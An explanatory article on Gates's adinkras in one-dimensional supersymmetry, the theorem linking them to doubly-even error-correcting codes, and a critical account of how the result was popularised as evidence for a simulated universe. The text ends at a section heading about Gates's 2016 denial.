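# S. James Gates's adinkras, error-correcting codes and the claim that we live in a simulation

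## What adinkras and error-correcting codes are

In 2008 the American physicist S. James Gates and five co-authors found binary error-correcting codes in the mathematics of supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between two kinds of particle. Engineers use codes of this kind to repair damaged digital data. Some people take the discovery as support for the simulation hypothesis, the claim that our universe is a computation that someone created.

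The finding is a theorem about graphs that physicists call adinkras, published by Doran, Faux and colleagues (2008) in *Relating Doubly-Even Error-Correcting Codes, Graphs, and Irreducible Representations of N-Extended Supersymmetry*. An adinkra's dots and coloured lines represent a set of supersymmetry equations, and the codes sort adinkras by shape. The idea of a simulation came up later, when Gates (2010) described the work to readers of the magazine *Physics World* in *Symbols of power*.

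### Supersymmetry with time as the only dimension

Physicists divide particles into fermions and bosons. Fermions, such as electrons and quarks, make up matter. Their spin, an intrinsic angular momentum, is half-integer (1/2, 3/2 and so on), and two identical fermions cannot occupy the same quantum state. Bosons, such as the photon, have whole-number spin, and any number of identical ones can share a state. Supersymmetry pairs every boson with a fermion. The electron, for instance, would have a bosonic partner called the "selectron". No experiment has found such a partner for any known particle.

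The equations describe fields, quantities that take a value at each place and time. Each kind of particle has its own field. A supersymmetry operation turns a boson's field into a fermion's field and vice versa. A set of fields that these operations transform into one another is called a supermultiplet. The number of independent operations, $N$, varies between theories, and the operations are labeled $Q_1$ to $Q_N$.

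The theorem about codes belongs to a drastically simplified version of supersymmetry in which time is the only dimension. *Designing supersymmetry* (Whitcher, 2022) describes all the bosons and fermions as living on a single point. Nothing can move, but the fields can still change over time. Physicists get a simplified theory from a full one by dropping the dependence on the three space coordinates. *Topological Characterization of Adinkra Heights* (Francis, Gates and colleagues, 2026) does this for the chiral supermultiplet, a standard object in four-dimensional supersymmetry, and gets four bosonic and four fermionic functions of time, with four operations acting on them.

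It is still an open question how much of the four-dimensional equations the one-dimensional version preserves. Gates and his students conjectured in 2001 that it could encode their properties, and in 2010 he still described the conjecture as unproven. Some supermultiplets that exist in time alone also have no counterpart in a world with space, so they can't be extended back to four dimensions.

In the simplified setting the operations obey one compact rule:

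$$\{Q_I, Q_J\} = 2\,\delta_{IJ}\,H$$

The curly brackets stand for the anticommutator, $\{A, B\} = AB + BA$. The symbol $\delta_{IJ}$ equals 1 when $I$ and $J$ are the same and 0 when they differ, so the rule combines two statements, one for each case. $H$ generates shifts in time, and it acts on a field by taking the time derivative and multiplying it by $i$, the square root of −1.

When $I = J$, it reduces to $Q_I^2 = H$, so applying the same operation twice to a field gives the field's rate of change in time, times $i$. When $I \neq J$, the right-hand side is zero and $Q_I Q_J = -Q_J Q_I$. Two different operations therefore anticommute, meaning that reversing their order changes the sign of the result.

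Whitcher gives two ways for one operation $Q$, one boson $\phi$ and one fermion $\psi$ to satisfy the rule. Either $Q\phi = \psi$ and $Q\psi = i\,d\phi/dt$, or $Q\phi = d\psi/dt$ and $Q\psi = i\phi$. In both cases, applying $Q$ twice introduces exactly one derivative. The cases differ only in whether the derivative appears when $Q$ acts on $\phi$ or on $\psi$, and an adinkra records that choice as height.

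### The rules for drawing an adinkra

Four operations acting on eight fields already give 32 equations, and any pattern is hard to see in a list that long. In *Adinkras*, a July 2004 preprint that *Physical Review D* published in 2005, Michael Faux and Gates proposed using diagrams instead. They named the diagrams after the Adinkra symbols of the Asante people of West Africa, which are visual motifs that express ideas hard to put into words. Gates credits Faux with suggesting the name, which is the only connection between the diagrams and the older symbols.

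The rules of the drawing are these:

- A white dot is a boson and a black dot is a fermion.
- Each operation has its own colour. Every dot has exactly one line of each colour, and the line leads to the field that the operation produces from it. Lines therefore always run between white and black.
- Starting anywhere and alternating between two colours (blue, green, blue, green), one is back at the start after four steps. Any two colours thus divide the graph into squares.
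- A solid line means a plus sign in the equation and a dashed line means a minus sign.
- Every line goes up or down by one level. A step up involves no derivative; a step down brings in a time derivative.
- Every two-colour square has an odd number of dashed lines, which is to say one or three.

A dot's height tracks the units in which physicists measure its field. The first adinkras showed this with arrows on the lines, pointing from lower fields to higher ones, and later papers stacked the dots instead. Otherwise the rules have hardly changed in twenty years. *A Combinatorial Introduction to Adinkras*, a 2024 survey by Donley, Gates and colleagues, defines adinkras with the same elements in the language of graph theory.

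A supermultiplet has an adinkra only if each operation turns a field into one other field, up to a sign, a factor of $i$ and a derivative. A single line cannot represent an operation that yields a mixture of several fields. In *Codes and Supersymmetry in One Dimension*, Doran, Faux and colleagues (2011) call supermultiplets that meet this condition "adinkraic", and the theorem about codes covers those.

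### A two-colour square, worked through

The smallest adinkra that shows all the rules is a square with two colours, which Gates used as the example in his article. He writes $D_1$ and $D_2$ in place of the research papers' $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. The $D$s are "super derivatives", a closely related kind of operator, but they have the same role in the drawing as the $Q$s.

Two white dots, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, sit on the lower level, and two black dots, $\Psi_1$ and $\Psi_2$, sit on the upper one. Green lines, for $D_1$, join $\Phi_1$ to $\Psi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ to $\Psi_2$. Red lines, for $D_2$, join $\Phi_1$ to $\Psi_2$ and $\Phi_2$ to $\Psi_1$. The last of these four lines is dashed. Physics World printed eight equations beside the figure, one for each line in each direction:

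| Equation | Line | Step |
|---|---|---|
| $D_1\Phi_1 = i\Psi_1$ | green, solid | up |
| $D_1\Phi_2 = i\Psi_2$ | green, solid | up |
| $D_2\Phi_1 = i\Psi_2$ | red, solid | up |
| $D_2\Phi_2 = -i\Psi_1$ | red, dashed | up |
| $D_1\Psi_1 = \partial_T\Phi_1$ | green, solid | down |
| $D_1\Psi_2 = \partial_T\Phi_2$ | green, solid | down |
| $D_2\Psi_1 = -\partial_T\Phi_2$ | red, dashed | down |
| $D_2\Psi_2 = \partial_T\Phi_1$ | red, solid | down |

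Each dot, together with a line attached to it, gives an equation. The left side is the dot's field with $D_1$ in front for a green line or $D_2$ for a red one, and the right side is the field at the other end of the line. If the line leads down from the starting dot, the time derivative $\partial_T$ goes before the field on the right, and a dashed line adds a minus sign. The drawing leaves out the factor of $i$, which by convention in this article appears whenever the operation starts from a boson.

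Now check the algebra on $\Phi_1$. Apply $D_2$ first and then $D_1$:

$$D_1 D_2 \Phi_1 = D_1(i\Psi_2) = i\,\partial_T\Phi_2$$

In the other order:

$$D_2 D_1 \Phi_1 = D_2(i\Psi_1) = -i\,\partial_T\Phi_2$$

The two results add to zero, so $D_1D_2 + D_2D_1 = 0$ on this field, and the same is true for the other three. Applying $D_1$ twice gives $D_1D_1\Phi_1 = D_1(i\Psi_1) = i\,\partial_T\Phi_1$, which is the time derivative the rule requires.

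The calculation also shows why the number of dashes must be odd. The two routes from $\Phi_1$ to $\Phi_2$, red then green and green then red, together make up the whole square. Anticommuting means that the two routes must end with opposite signs, which happens only if one has an odd number of dashes and the other an even number, so the total is odd. If the dashed line were solid, both routes would give $+i\,\partial_T\Phi_2$, and their sum would be $2i\,\partial_T\Phi_2$ instead of zero, which would break the supersymmetry.

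There is more freedom in choosing heights than in choosing dashes. Lifting $\Phi_2$ above the two black dots turns the square into a diamond. The step from $\Psi_2$ to $\Phi_2$ now goes up, so $D_1\Psi_2 = \Phi_2$ with no derivative, and the derivative moves to the step back down, $D_1\Phi_2 = i\,\partial_T\Psi_2$. This gives a different supermultiplet on the same network of lines. The number of possible height assignments grows very fast with dimension. Francis and colleagues count 990 for the four-dimensional cube and 395,094 for the five-dimensional one. The codes concern the network itself, meaning which dots the coloured lines connect, and have nothing to do with the heights.

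Gates acknowledges that the square is too simple to correspond to equations with physical meaning, apart from a link to the Pauli matrices, which describe the spin of fermions. The three-colour cube is also too simple. Physics that a student would recognise, such as Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, needs four colours, and the codes also first appear with four colours.

### How a code repairs errors

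A scratch or a burst of radio interference can turn a 0 into a 1 in a message. If every possible string of bits is a valid message, the receiver can't detect the error. The solution is to send extra bits so that only a few strings are valid, a method the mathematician Richard Hamming made systematic in 1950. The valid strings are called codewords, and together they form the code.

The code {0000, 1111} carries one bit of information. The sender transmits 0000 to mean 0 and 1111 to mean 1. If 0100 arrives, it differs from 0000 in one place and from 1111 in three, so the receiver reads it as 0000, assuming that one error is more likely than three. If 0110 arrives, it differs from both 0000 and 1111 in two places, so the receiver can detect an error but cannot correct it. If three bits flip, 0000 may arrive as 0111, which the receiver misreads as 1111.

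The distance between two strings is the number of places in which they differ, and the smallest distance between any two codewords determines how many flipped bits a code can detect or correct. If all codewords are at least three apart, the receiver can correct any single flipped bit. If they are at least four apart, the receiver can also detect two flipped bits without mistaking them for a single flip of another codeword. Correction requires a sender who transmits only codewords and a receiver who has the list of codewords and a procedure for finding the one nearest to the string received.

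Sending everything four times is wasteful, and practical codes use fewer extra bits. In Quanta Magazine's *How Can Math Protect Our Data?*, the computer scientist Mary Wootters gives the example of sending two bits followed by a third that is 0 if their sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The codewords are 000, 011, 101 and 110, and any two of them differ in two positions. If one bit goes missing and the receiver knows which, the other two determine it. If a bit flips at an unknown position, the receiver can tell only that there is an error.

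Both examples are binary linear codes, which means the bitwise sum of any two codewords is also a codeword. Bitwise addition works column by column without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0 and 011 + 101 = 110. The sum has a 1 exactly where the two strings differ, so the distance between two codewords is the number of 1s in their sum.

### Doubly-even and self-dual codes

The weight of a codeword is the number of 1s in it. A code is doubly-even if every codeword's weight is divisible by four. The code {0000, 1111} is doubly-even because its codewords have weights 0 and 4. Wootters's code is not doubly-even, because three of its codewords have weight 2.

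Any doubly-even code with more than one codeword can correct errors. The sum of two different codewords is a nonzero codeword, so its weight is at least four, which means the two differ in at least four places. That is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two, as Doran and colleagues noted in 2008. They also noted that supersymmetry excludes codewords of weight 5 or 6, which would be acceptable in engineering, where much of the research on codes is concerned only with keeping weights above some minimum.

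Self-duality is a separate property. Say that two strings overlap evenly if the number of positions where both have a 1 is even (zero counts). A code is self-dual if it consists of exactly those strings that overlap evenly with every one of its codewords. Being doubly-even gets a code halfway there. For any two strings $v$ and $w$,

$$\mathrm{wt}(v + w) = \mathrm{wt}(v) + \mathrm{wt}(w) - 2 \times (\text{number of shared 1s}),$$

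and if all three weights are multiples of four, the number of shared 1s has to be even. The codewords of a doubly-even code therefore always overlap evenly with one another. To be self-dual, the code must also leave out no string that passes the test.

The code {0000, 1111} is doubly-even but not self-dual, because it leaves out some strings that overlap evenly with both of its codewords. Every string overlaps evenly with 0000, and any string of even weight overlaps evenly with 1111. Eight four-bit strings have even weight, and the code leaves out six of them, such as 0011. The larger code {0000, 0011, 1100, 1111} is self-dual but not doubly-even, because two of its codewords have weight 2.

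The length of a self-dual code is twice its dimension, where a code of dimension $k$ has $2^k$ codewords. A doubly-even code can be self-dual only if its length is divisible by eight. The smallest code with both properties is the extended Hamming code, which has 16 codewords of eight bits each.

Popular accounts often treat doubly-even and self-dual as the same property, a habit that goes back to the 2010 article. Gates writes there that the codes in adinkras belong to the family of "doubly even self-dual linear binary error-correcting block codes" and presents 1111 as its simplest case. The four-bit code does not belong to that family. The theorem requires the codes to be doubly-even, but it does not require them to be self-dual.

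## Why doubly-even codes appear in adinkras

Weights have to be divisible by four because different supersymmetry operations anticommute, meaning that swapping two of them in a product flips its sign. The resulting sign lets two dots of an adinkra merge into one only if the number of operations in the product is a multiple of four. Doran and colleagues outlined the argument in 2008 and published the full proof in 2011.

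### Labelling the corners of a cube

A string of $N$ bits can describe which of the $N$ operations $Q$ are applied to a single bosonic field $\phi$, with a 1 for each operation applied and a 0 for each one left out. For $N = 4$, 0000 stands for $\phi$ itself, 1000 for $Q_1\phi$ and 0110 for $Q_2Q_3\phi$. Applying the same $Q$ twice only gives the time derivative of a field that already has a string, and changing the order only changes the sign. The $2^N$ strings therefore cover everything the operations can produce from $\phi$.

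Applying one more $Q$ changes one bit. If we connect every two strings that differ in a single bit, using the colour of the $Q$ that changes that bit, we get an $N$-dimensional cube, which is a square for $N = 2$, an ordinary cube for $N = 3$ and a tesseract with 16 corners for $N = 4$. Strings with an even number of 1s are bosons and strings with an odd number are fermions, since each $Q$ turns one kind into the other.

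The cube is already an adinkra, but it is large, with 256 dots for eight operations. Folding it means treating certain corners as the same field, and most choices of corners break the supersymmetry.

### Which corners can merge

Suppose the corner 00…0 merges with a corner whose string has $w$ 1s, and write $\mu$ for the product of those $w$ operations. Then $\mu\phi$ has to be $\phi$ again, up to a sign and some time derivatives:

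$$\mu\phi = \pm H^{w/2}\phi$$

A boson can merge only with a boson, so $w$ is even. The $w$ lines now form a closed route. Under the drawing rules, each step down brings in a derivative, and each step that starts from a boson brings in a factor of $i$. Half the steps go down and half start from a boson, so together they give $w/2$ factors of $H$.

Now apply $\mu$ again. Whichever sign it was, it squares to plus, so $\mu^2\phi = H^w\phi$. But the algebra also fixes $\mu^2$ directly. Bringing the two copies of each $Q$ together takes $w(w-1)/2$ swaps, each swap flips the sign, and each matched pair becomes an $H$:

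$$\mu^2 = (-1)^{w(w-1)/2}\,H^w$$

The number of swaps is 1 for $w = 2$, 6 for $w = 4$, 15 for $w = 6$ and 28 for $w = 8$, so the sign alternates between minus and plus. The two results agree only if $w$ is divisible by four. Otherwise $H^w\phi$ equals its own negative, which makes it zero, and $\phi$ can no longer vary freely in time. (A product of five operations also squares with a plus sign, after ten swaps, but it would merge a boson with a fermion.)

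The two-colour square, with bosons $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ and fermions $\Psi_1$ and $\Psi_2$, shows the failure at $w = 2$. *Topology Types of Adinkras and the Corresponding Representations of N-Extended Supersymmetry* (Doran, Faux and colleagues, 2008) sets the two bosons equal. The green lines lead from $\Phi_1$ to $\Psi_1$ and from $\Phi_2$ to $\Psi_2$, so the two fermions must also be equal. The red lines lead from $\Phi_1$ to $\Psi_2$ and, because of the dash, from $\Phi_2$ to $-\Psi_1$, so each fermion must be the negative of the other. Both fermions are then zero, which makes the boson's time derivative zero too and reduces the supermultiplet to a single constant.

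Merging two corners forces all the others to merge too. If 00…0 merges with a string $x$, then for each colour, the lines of that colour from the two corners must lead to the same field. Repeating this step merges every corner $v$ with $v + x$, where $+$ means bitwise addition.

One can fold a cube more than once if the mergers are compatible. Suppose 00…0 merges with both $x$ and $y$, and call the corresponding products $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$. Applying both products to $\phi$ in either order gives the same power of $H$ with the same sign, so $\mu_x\mu_y$ must equal $\mu_y\mu_x$. Each product contains an even number of $Q$s, so moving one past the other flips the sign once for each $Q$ they share. They must therefore share an even number of $Q$s, which is exactly the condition for the weight of $x + y$ to be divisible by four.

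That is consistent, because $x + y$ also merges with 00…0. So the strings that merge with 00…0 include the sum of any two of them, and each string's weight is divisible by four, which makes them a doubly-even code.

No cube folds below $N = 4$, because a string needs at least four bits to contain four 1s. With five operations there are five strings of weight four, but any two of them share three $Q$s, so their sum has the forbidden weight of two. For example, 11110 + 01111 = 10001. A five-colour cube can therefore fold only once, using any one of the five strings.

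### Four colours: 16 dots become 8

With $N = 4$ the only candidate is 1111, and folding merges every corner of the tesseract with the opposite one:

| Merged bosons | Merged fermions |
|---|---|
| 0000 and 1111 | 1000 and 0111 |
| 1100 and 0011 | 0100 and 1011 |
| 1010 and 0101 | 0010 and 1101 |
| 1001 and 0110 | 0001 and 1110 |

The equations behind the table all follow from the merger of 0000 with 1111. Choosing the plus sign,

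$$Q_1Q_2Q_3Q_4\,\phi = H^2\phi$$

Applying $Q_1$ to both sides and canceling one $H$ gives $Q_2Q_3Q_4\phi = HQ_1\phi$, which merges 0111 with 1000. Applying $Q_2$ to that equation and canceling another $H$ gives $Q_3Q_4\phi = -Q_1Q_2\phi$, which merges 0011 with 1100 up to a minus sign.

Merged dots must also be at the same height. In the cube built up from $\phi$, the dot 1111 is four levels above 0000, and *Topology Types* shows that the cube cannot be folded in that arrangement. It can be folded when all the bosons are on one level and all the fermions are on the next.

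The choice between plus and minus in the first equation gives two physically different supermultiplets, called chiral and twisted chiral. Their adinkras have the same network, but solid and dashed lines are swapped in one colour, and no redefinition of the fields removes the difference.

Francis and colleagues carried out both folds on the real scalar superfield, a standard 16-dot object in four-dimensional supersymmetry. They adjusted the heights of its dots with time integrals, then paired the dots. Adding the two fields in each pair gave the twisted chiral adinkra, and subtracting them gave the chiral one. So the 16-dot adinkra contains both 8-dot adinkras, and folding selects one of them.

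### Eight colours: 256 dots become 16

With eight operations, up to four independent mergers fit together. One suitable set is 11110000, 00111100, 00001111 and 10101010. Each has weight four, and any two of them share either two 1s or none. Adding them in all combinations gives the 16 words of the extended Hamming code:

$$\begin{matrix}
00000000 & 11110000 & 00111100 & 00001111\\
10101010 & 11001100 & 11111111 & 01011010\\
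00110011 & 10010110 & 10100101 & 11000011\\
01100110 & 01010101 & 10011001 & 01101001
\end{matrix}$$

Each of the four mergers halves the number of dots, from 256 to 128, 64, 32 and finally 16. Each final dot stands for 16 corners of the original cube. Eight of the final dots are bosons and eight are fermions, and a line joins every boson to every fermion.

This adinkra can't get any smaller. Each boson has eight lines, one of each colour, and they must lead to eight different fermions. If two led to the same fermion, going out along one and back along the other would make a closed route with two colours, and the code would contain a word of weight two, which a doubly-even code can't. By the same reasoning, a four-colour adinkra needs at least four fermions, which is the number the folded tesseract has.

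The folding can also stop early, because any smaller code inside the extended Hamming code gives a valid adinkra with more dots. Eight-colour codes come in eight types, counting the unfolded cube and ignoring the order of the colours.

### The theorem and its converse

Every connected adinkra, meaning one in a single piece, comes from folding a cube by a doubly-even code. The code can be read from the adinkra by picking a starting dot and a set of colours, then following one line of each chosen colour in turn. If the route ends where it began, the code contains the string with 1s for those colours and 0s for the rest. In the folded tesseract, following all four colours leads back to the start, so 1111 is in the code. Following only the second and fourth colours leads to a different dot, so 0101 is not.

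The order of the colours doesn't matter, because any two colours form squares, and Doran and colleagues prove that the starting dot doesn't matter either. They then show that the adinkra's coloured network is identical to the cube folded by this code. The signs rule out any code that isn't doubly-even, for the reason given above.

Conversely, every doubly-even code gives an adinkra. The construction replaces the $Q$s with matrices that anticommute in the same way but square to 1 instead of $H$. Each codeword becomes a product $g$ of these matrices. Because its weight is divisible by four, $g^2 = 1$, so $(1+g)/2$ is a projection, which keeps one half of the fields and discards the other. Any two codewords overlap in an even number of places, so the projections commute and can be applied one after another. A code of dimension $k$ leaves $2^{N-k}$ dots. Putting the derivatives and factors of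 $i$ back in gives a supermultiplet.

Codes and networks match one-to-one as long as the lines keep their colours. Without the colours, it is unclear whether two codes that differ by more than the order of their columns could give the same network. The 2011 paper left this question open, and *Adinkras & Genomics in Sixteen Color Systems (I)* (2025) still describes the answer as unproven.

Different codes can, however, describe the same supermultiplet. For $N = 10$, two types of code fold the cube as far as possible. But with all the bosons on the lower level and all the fermions on the upper one, there is only one smallest supermultiplet, so both adinkras must describe it, using different choices of fields. Different codes always give different supermultiplets if a single boson sits at one end of the diagram and the distance from it sets the height of every other dot.

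### Counting the codes

The theorem turns a question about supersymmetry into one coding theorists had already worked on. In *Topology Types*, Doran and colleagues listed the possibilities up to $N = 26$, and the 2011 paper extended the count to $N = 28$. For minimal supermultiplets, which have the fewest fields, the count reaches $N = 32$, the largest number that string theory and its extensions need. In 2024, Donley and colleagues still gave $N = 28$ as the limit of the full classification.

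The table shows the minimal cases when $N$ is a multiple of four, ignoring the order of the columns in a code:

| $N$ | Dots in the cube | Dots after maximal folding | Dimension of the code | Number of codes | Self-dual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 4 | 1 | yes |
| 12 | 4,096 | 128 | 5 | 2 | no |
| 16 | 65,536 | 256 | 8 | 2 | yes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,048 | 9 | 10 | no |
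| 24 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 | 12 | 9 | yes |
| 28 | 268,435,456 | 32,768 | 13 | 151 | no |
| 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 65,536 | 16 | 85 | yes |

John Conway and Vera Pless tried to list the 85 codes at $N = 32$ in 1980. They and Neil Sloane corrected the list in 1990, and a more systematic search confirmed it in 2007. Doran and colleagues calculate that the complete list of codes up to $N = 32$, including the non-minimal ones, has at least 1.1 trillion entries, of which they had computed only a small fraction.

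### Self-duality and the trivial code

The last column of the table shows that self-dual codes occur in adinkras only when $N$ is a multiple of eight, and then only for the maximal folding. For example, an eight-colour adinkra with 32 dots is valid, but its code is not self-dual.

The idea that adinkra codes are self-dual in general also appears in research papers. *A Computer Algorithm For Engineering Off-Shell Multiplets With Four Supercharges* (2012) attributes the folded tesseract to "self-dual" codes, although the code involved, {0000, 1111}, is not self-dual. *Sixteen Color Systems* matches adinkra networks with self-dual doubly-even codes, which is correct for the maximally folded 16-colour adinkras it studies but not for adinkras in general.

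Supersymmetry doesn't need an error-correcting code. The unfolded cube satisfies all the rules, yet its code contains only the word 00…0, so it can't carry any information. With one, two or three operations, this trivial code is the only one possible. Nontrivial codes are necessary only for building the smallest supermultiplets with four or more operations, which I think is a real reason for physicists to care about them.

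### What the code does in an adinkra

A code in an adinkra lists the corners of the cube that stand for the same field as 00…0. The codewords carry no message, because nobody chooses one to send. *Topology Types* says in its introduction to codes, "we do not assign meaning to the codewords".

An adinkra also has no noise and no decoder. Its strings are fixed labels on a graph, and a field can take any value without changing a bit of its label. A receiver using the code {0000, 1111} would treat 0111 as a damaged 1111 and correct it. In the folded tesseract, 0111 is one of the two labels of a fermion, and the same correction would replace that fermion with the boson $\phi$. The strings outside the code, which a receiver would treat as errors, label all the other fields.

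Engineers use the spacing between codewords to correct errors. In adinkras, that spacing is a by-product of the signs in supersymmetry, and nothing in the equations uses it.

### From one dimension to four

The theorem classifies the networks of adinkras, but not all supermultiplets. Even when time is the only dimension, some supermultiplets have no adinkra, however one redefines their fields. *Weaving Worldsheet Supermultiplets from the Worldlines Within* (2011) leaves open whether supermultiplets with adinkras cover everything supersymmetry allows in a spacetime with space as well as time.

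There is some evidence that the one-dimensional results carry over to four dimensions. Each supersymmetry in four-dimensional spacetime becomes four operations in one dimension. Doran and colleagues compared the minimal sizes in the table with what physicists knew about four-dimensional supermultiplets. The sizes matched for one and two supersymmetries, and agreed with a theoretical argument for three and with the one known example for four. But a matching number of fields doesn't show how to rebuild the four-dimensional equations.

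Rebuilding higher-dimensional supermultiplets from one-dimensional ones is harder because they must obey Lorentz symmetry, the requirement that the laws look the same to observers in relative motion. *Dimensional Enhancement via Supersymmetry* (2009) used this requirement to develop a test for supermultiplets with four operations. Given how the operations act in time, Lorentz symmetry determines how they must act in the space directions, and some one-dimensional supermultiplets fail the resulting conditions. *On Dimensional Extension of Supersymmetry* (2011) dealt with adding just one space dimension, and the 2012 computer algorithm automated a test of that kind. Among the four-colour adinkras with eight dots, it picked out the chiral and twisted chiral supermultiplets, which have two bosons at the bottom, four fermions in the middle and two bosons at the top.

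A dot in an adinkra shows whether a field is a boson or a fermion but not its spin, which a four-dimensional theory needs. In 2020 Gates and his collaborators introduced "adynkras", which replace the dots with symbols that specify how each field behaves under rotations and changes of speed. *Adynkra Genomes, Adynkrafields, and the 4D, N = 1 Supergravity Superfield Prepotential* (Gates and Hu, 2024) tests the method on six known four-dimensional supermultiplets, including the one for supergravity, the supersymmetric theory of gravity. The method gave the same fields as the standard one, level by level, but not all the numerical coefficients.

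This is progress on the four-dimensional problem, but it doesn't extend the theorem about codes. Gates and Hu write that adynkras need a different foundation from the hypercubes behind adinkras, and their construction doesn't fold a cube by a code. In the other direction, from four dimensions to one, Francis and colleagues report in 2026 that every four-dimensional supermultiplet with one supersymmetry studied so far breaks up into chiral and twisted chiral adinkras when reduced to time alone, but they present this as a pattern found case by case, without a general proof.

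Gates's larger goal is supergravity in eleven dimensions, which is closely tied to string theory. The adynkra method has produced a candidate for supergravity's basic field, but Gates and Hu conjecture that the candidate still contains smaller supermultiplets, which they don't yet know how to separate.

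## How the result became a claim about a simulated universe

By the end of 2009 Gates was linking the codes to the *Matrix* films, in which people unknowingly live in a computer-generated virtual reality. On 2 December he gave a talk called *Is reality a "matrix"?* (2009) at the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics. Only the title alludes to the films. In the abstract, Gates promised a new connection between supersymmetry, geometry and computer science, and wrote that classifying a geometrical structure in the equations depends on "self-dual error correcting codes". The theorem requires the codes only to be doubly-even, so the mix-up with self-duality began before his 2010 article.

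### The argument of "Symbols of Power"

Gates wrote in the opening paragraphs of the Physics World article that adinkras may contain hints that our universe could be a computer simulation. He returned to the idea in the last section, "Life in the Matrix?", after explaining how the codeword 1111 folds the four-dimensional cube.

Gates started from the mathematical result that codes control the structure of supersymmetry equations. He knew of no other case where information theory and theoretical physics mix at such a deep level. He then asked whether codes might also control the structure of reality.

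Gates cited in support the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, who coined the phrase "it from bit". In 1990 Wheeler suggested that every "it", including particles, force fields and even spacetime, derives its existence from bits, by which he meant the yes-or-no answers that observers get from measurements. Gates had thought this crazy as a young physicist. But he quoted Richard Feynman, Wheeler's former student, who said that Wheeler's crazy ideas often had a kernel of truth. One such idea, treating the positron as an electron travelling back in time, contributed to the work that won Feynman a Nobel prize.

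Wheeler's record is a reason to consider strange ideas, but his bits are different from those in an adinkra. His are the outcomes of measurements, while a bit in a codeword records whether a particular supersymmetry operation belongs to a product, which nobody measures. Wheeler's idea doesn't involve a programmer either. He used the term "participatory universe" because he thought the questions observers ask help to make the universe what it is.

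Gates's biggest step was to conclude, from the role of codes in supersymmetry equations, that codes might occur throughout nature and even be "embedded in the essence of reality". This inference from equations to the world holds only if the world is supersymmetric, and earlier in the article he had told readers that nobody had yet observed the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts. He went on to say that if codes are part of reality, we "might have something in common with" the *Matrix* films.

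Gates then told readers who found this crazy that they could be right, and cited physicist Eugene Wigner's 1960 warning that the same mathematics can appear in unrelated systems. For example, π occurs in the measurement of both circles and population distributions, but that doesn't mean populations are related to circles.

In the final paragraph, Gates imagines a theoretical physicist inside the Matrix who wonders how to find out whether the world is a simulation. He suggests that one way would be to look for codes in the laws of physics. He leaves the reader to decide whether Wigner's warning applies to the physicists in the Matrix "and to us". The story is persuasive partly because the reader already knows that this physicist lives in a simulation, whereas real physicists don't know whether they do.

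The article raises the possibility that we live in a simulation but never asserts that we do. Still, Gates begins and ends with the idea, and readers will probably remember the Matrix more than anything else in the article.

### "Computer code" on stage in 2011

The idea reached a much larger audience through a panel discussion on theories of everything at the American Museum of Natural History in New York on 7 March 2011. Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who directs the museum's planetarium, moderated. The museum's printed programme, *2011 Asimov Debate Program*, already credited Gates's group with finding "computer communications codes" in the equations of superstring theory. The University of Maryland, where Gates worked, described one of his talks in similar words.

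According to the American Museum of Natural History's official transcript, *2011 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2011), Gates told the audience that computer codes like those in a web browser were buried in the adinkras on the screen behind Tyson. He said this left him wondering whether he lived in the Matrix. Tyson asked if he meant that there was computer code "writ in the fabric of the cosmos". Gates answered, "Into the equations that we want to use to describe the cosmos, yes."

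This answer corrects half of Tyson's phrase. It replaces the fabric of the cosmos with equations, but accepts "computer code". When Tyson asked whether the codes merely resembled computer code, Gates insisted that they were a special kind of it, which he said Claude Shannon had invented in the 1940s. (He meant Richard Hamming's codes, and corrected the name five years later.)

Tyson then asked whether some entity had programmed the universe. "Well, I didn't say that," Gates replied. But moments later he said he had never expected that *The Matrix* "might be an accurate representation of the place in which I live."

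Gates's most careful statement came in reply to another panellist, the physicist Lee Smolin, who argued that we don't live in the Matrix. Smolin said that in the real world it is always some particular moment, whereas an equation has no flow of time, so the world can't be just mathematics. Gates objected that Smolin kept using the word "is", while his own word was "describe". He said that if supersymmetry describes our universe, which the Large Hadron Collider was going to test, then he could show that the description contains codes. Smolin did not disagree with that.

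An audience member exposed a problem with the phrase "computer code" by asking what the instructions were, since such code normally consists of instructions for a processor. Gates explained how computers add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors in it. He named no instructions, and said of the codes in the equations, "We have no idea what these things are doing there." When someone else asked for a prediction or a test, he said he couldn't give one.

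The exchange with Tyson later circulated as a video clip. A forum thread, *Have physicists found "Intelligent Code in Fabric of Space"?*, takes its name from the title of one version, which also described Tyson as freaking out. Nobody in the exchange called the code intelligent, and Gates had corrected the word "fabric". Blerds' *The Discovery That Theoretical Physicist Jim Gates Has Made Between Computer Code* (2015) describes Tyson as left "Speechless". This has some basis, since Tyson said that his mind was being blown and that he needed to be silent for a minute. One forum member thought that Tyson had simply become sceptical.

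### DNA, a browser and a list of speculations

A year later Gates discussed the codes with Krista Tippett in *Uncovering the Codes for Reality* (2012), an episode of On Being, her American radio programme about meaning and religion. Tippett told listeners in her introduction that he "sees codes embedded in reality". Gates began by saying that no experiment had found supersymmetry. He recalled that he and his colleagues, three physicists and three mathematicians in all, took at least eight months to admit how bizarre their result was.

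Gates retold the story of the physicist in the Matrix and added that the same thing had already happened to him. He also compared finding the codes in the equations to a biologist studying an animal and eventually running into DNA. The comparison is a fair description of his surprise but a misleading one of the codes, since cells use the instructions in DNA to build an animal, while an adinkra's code only lists which corners of a cube stand for the same field.

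Gates then repeated Wigner's warning. He said that finding codes like a browser's in supersymmetry equations doesn't mean that a browser is related to reality, "but it's fun to think ..."

The tone is lighter still in the slides for Gates's joint talk with Christopher Rose of Rutgers University. In *Is Reality An Error Correcting Code?*, Rose and Gates (2013) joke about showing that physics is really communication theory. Their list of speculations about what the codes mean starts with "Fluke?" and includes the ideas that nature "protects" adinkras that fold and that there was natural selection during the Big Bang. They don't suggest a programmer. They ask "What are perturbations?", a good question because a code can protect something only if there are errors to protect it from. The slides also repeat the mix-up with self-duality.

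### Gates's denial in 2016

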